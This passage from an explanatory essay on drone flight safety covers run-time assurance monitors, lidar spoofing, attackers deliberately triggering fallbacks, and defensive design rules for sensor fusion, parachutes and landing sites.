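The fallback works only if something triggers it in time, and the software most likely to be misled is the complex software that flies the aircraft. Engineers therefore add a simpler program to monitor it. In the Simplex architecture, which *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) traces to work by Seto, Sha and colleagues, a capable but unverified controller flies the vehicle in normal conditions. A monitor switches to a simple, verified controller when the vehicle nears the edge of its safe range. This general approach is called run-time assurance. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) says it reached drone practice through the ASTM F3269 standard, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a related safety filter on the VISTA F-16, a research jet.

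For height, the monitor could be a single comparison. If h_low is the lower end of the fused interval, v the speed of descent, t the reaction time, a the deceleration and c the clearance to preserve, the monitor takes over when

$$h_{low} \le v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} + c$$

With the values used for the abort and a clearance of 2 m, the monitor acts when the lower end reaches 5.75 m. If the radar altimeter sets the lower end 1.5 m below the true height, the drone is then 7.25 m up and stops at 3.5 m. If the monitor relied only on the spoofed lidar, which reads 12 m too high, it would never act, because the reading would still be 12 m at impact.

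The verified controller does not help if the monitor's measurements are false, and there is little research on this problem. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, which deals with radio networks rather than aircraft, found that the strongest existing guarantee for an imperfect monitor assumes random errors with known rates. It found no work on an attacker who corrupts the monitor's inputs. A monitor's published failure rates therefore help little against spoofing, for the same reason that multiplying failure rates stops being valid in certification.

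*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* places a guard at the level of the actuators to protect against a compromised autopilot, because an attacker who has broken into the software can also reach a monitor written in software. A laser on the ground leaves the software intact, so against lidar interference the choice of inputs matters more than where the monitor runs. The monitor should have at least one height source that does not use light and that the main software cannot adjust, because PX4 and similar filters may shift the barometer reading to match a drifting rangefinder.

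*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the same pattern to perception. It notes that copies of a program share design faults, while different algorithms or kinds of sensing have fewer failures in common. On a landing helicopter, the simple checker could be a radar altimeter with a minimum-height rule, running alongside the lidar software that judges slopes and obstacles. The checker would not detect a small box on the site, so it would protect against only some hazards.

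### When the attacker wants the fallback

An attacker may want to trigger the fallback. If a delivery drone turns back whenever its lidar readings look suspicious, an attacker can use interference to stop the delivery. If the drone lands on the spot instead, it may come down next to the attacker. Hallyburton and Pajic's tests on a ground vehicle ended in emergency stops and abandoned missions as well as a collision.

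In a simulation by Ivanov and colleagues, an attacker who controlled one of four speed sensors could trigger an override without pushing the true speed out of range. Three ground robots drove in line at 10 mph, and the override took control if the fused speed interval went above 10.5 or below 9.5 mph. When the least precise sensors sent their readings first, the attacker widened the interval enough to cross the upper limit in 17.4 per cent of runs and the lower limit in 17.7 per cent. When the most precise sensors sent first, the interval crossed neither limit in any run.

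Ignoring suspicious readings would remove this weakness but bring back the crashes. It is better to match the response to how easily the aircraft can undo it. Ignoring the lidar has almost no drawback in cruise, and if the other sources still give a usable height, the flight can continue and the attacker gains nothing. Climbing and turning back use time and battery. Stopping the motors, opening a parachute or landing immediately can't be undone, so these should require agreement from sensors that a single attack can't affect at the same time.

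*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes how an adversary could order a drone's parachute open while the drone is climbing, because current flight software does not first check whether the conditions for opening it are met. The study proposes a monitor that compares each command with rules for its intended use and runs in software isolated from the rest. The study concerns malicious commands, but commands from the drone's own failsafe need the same check. A parachute should open only if sources other than the lidar confirm that the drone is falling.

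The choice of fallback site also matters, because an attacker can wait at a field where the drone always lands when its lidar fails. Preparing several sites and choosing partly at random among those within range makes the fallback less useful to a thief. The operator can also look for patterns across flights. If drones lose their lidar on 3 per cent of approaches for ordinary reasons, five losses in a row at one address would happen by chance about once in 40 million sets of five. The cause could be a laser, dust or a glass façade, and in each case the operator should suspend that address until someone has inspected it.

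The software also needs a rule for accepting the lidar again. If it does this as soon as the readings agree with the other sources, an attacker can switch the interference on and off, and the height estimate can jump by more than a metre each time. A stricter rule would keep the lidar out of the height estimate until the drone has moved well away from where the trouble began and the lidar has correctly tracked a deliberate climb or descent. A lidar rejected during a landing should stay out until the next flight.
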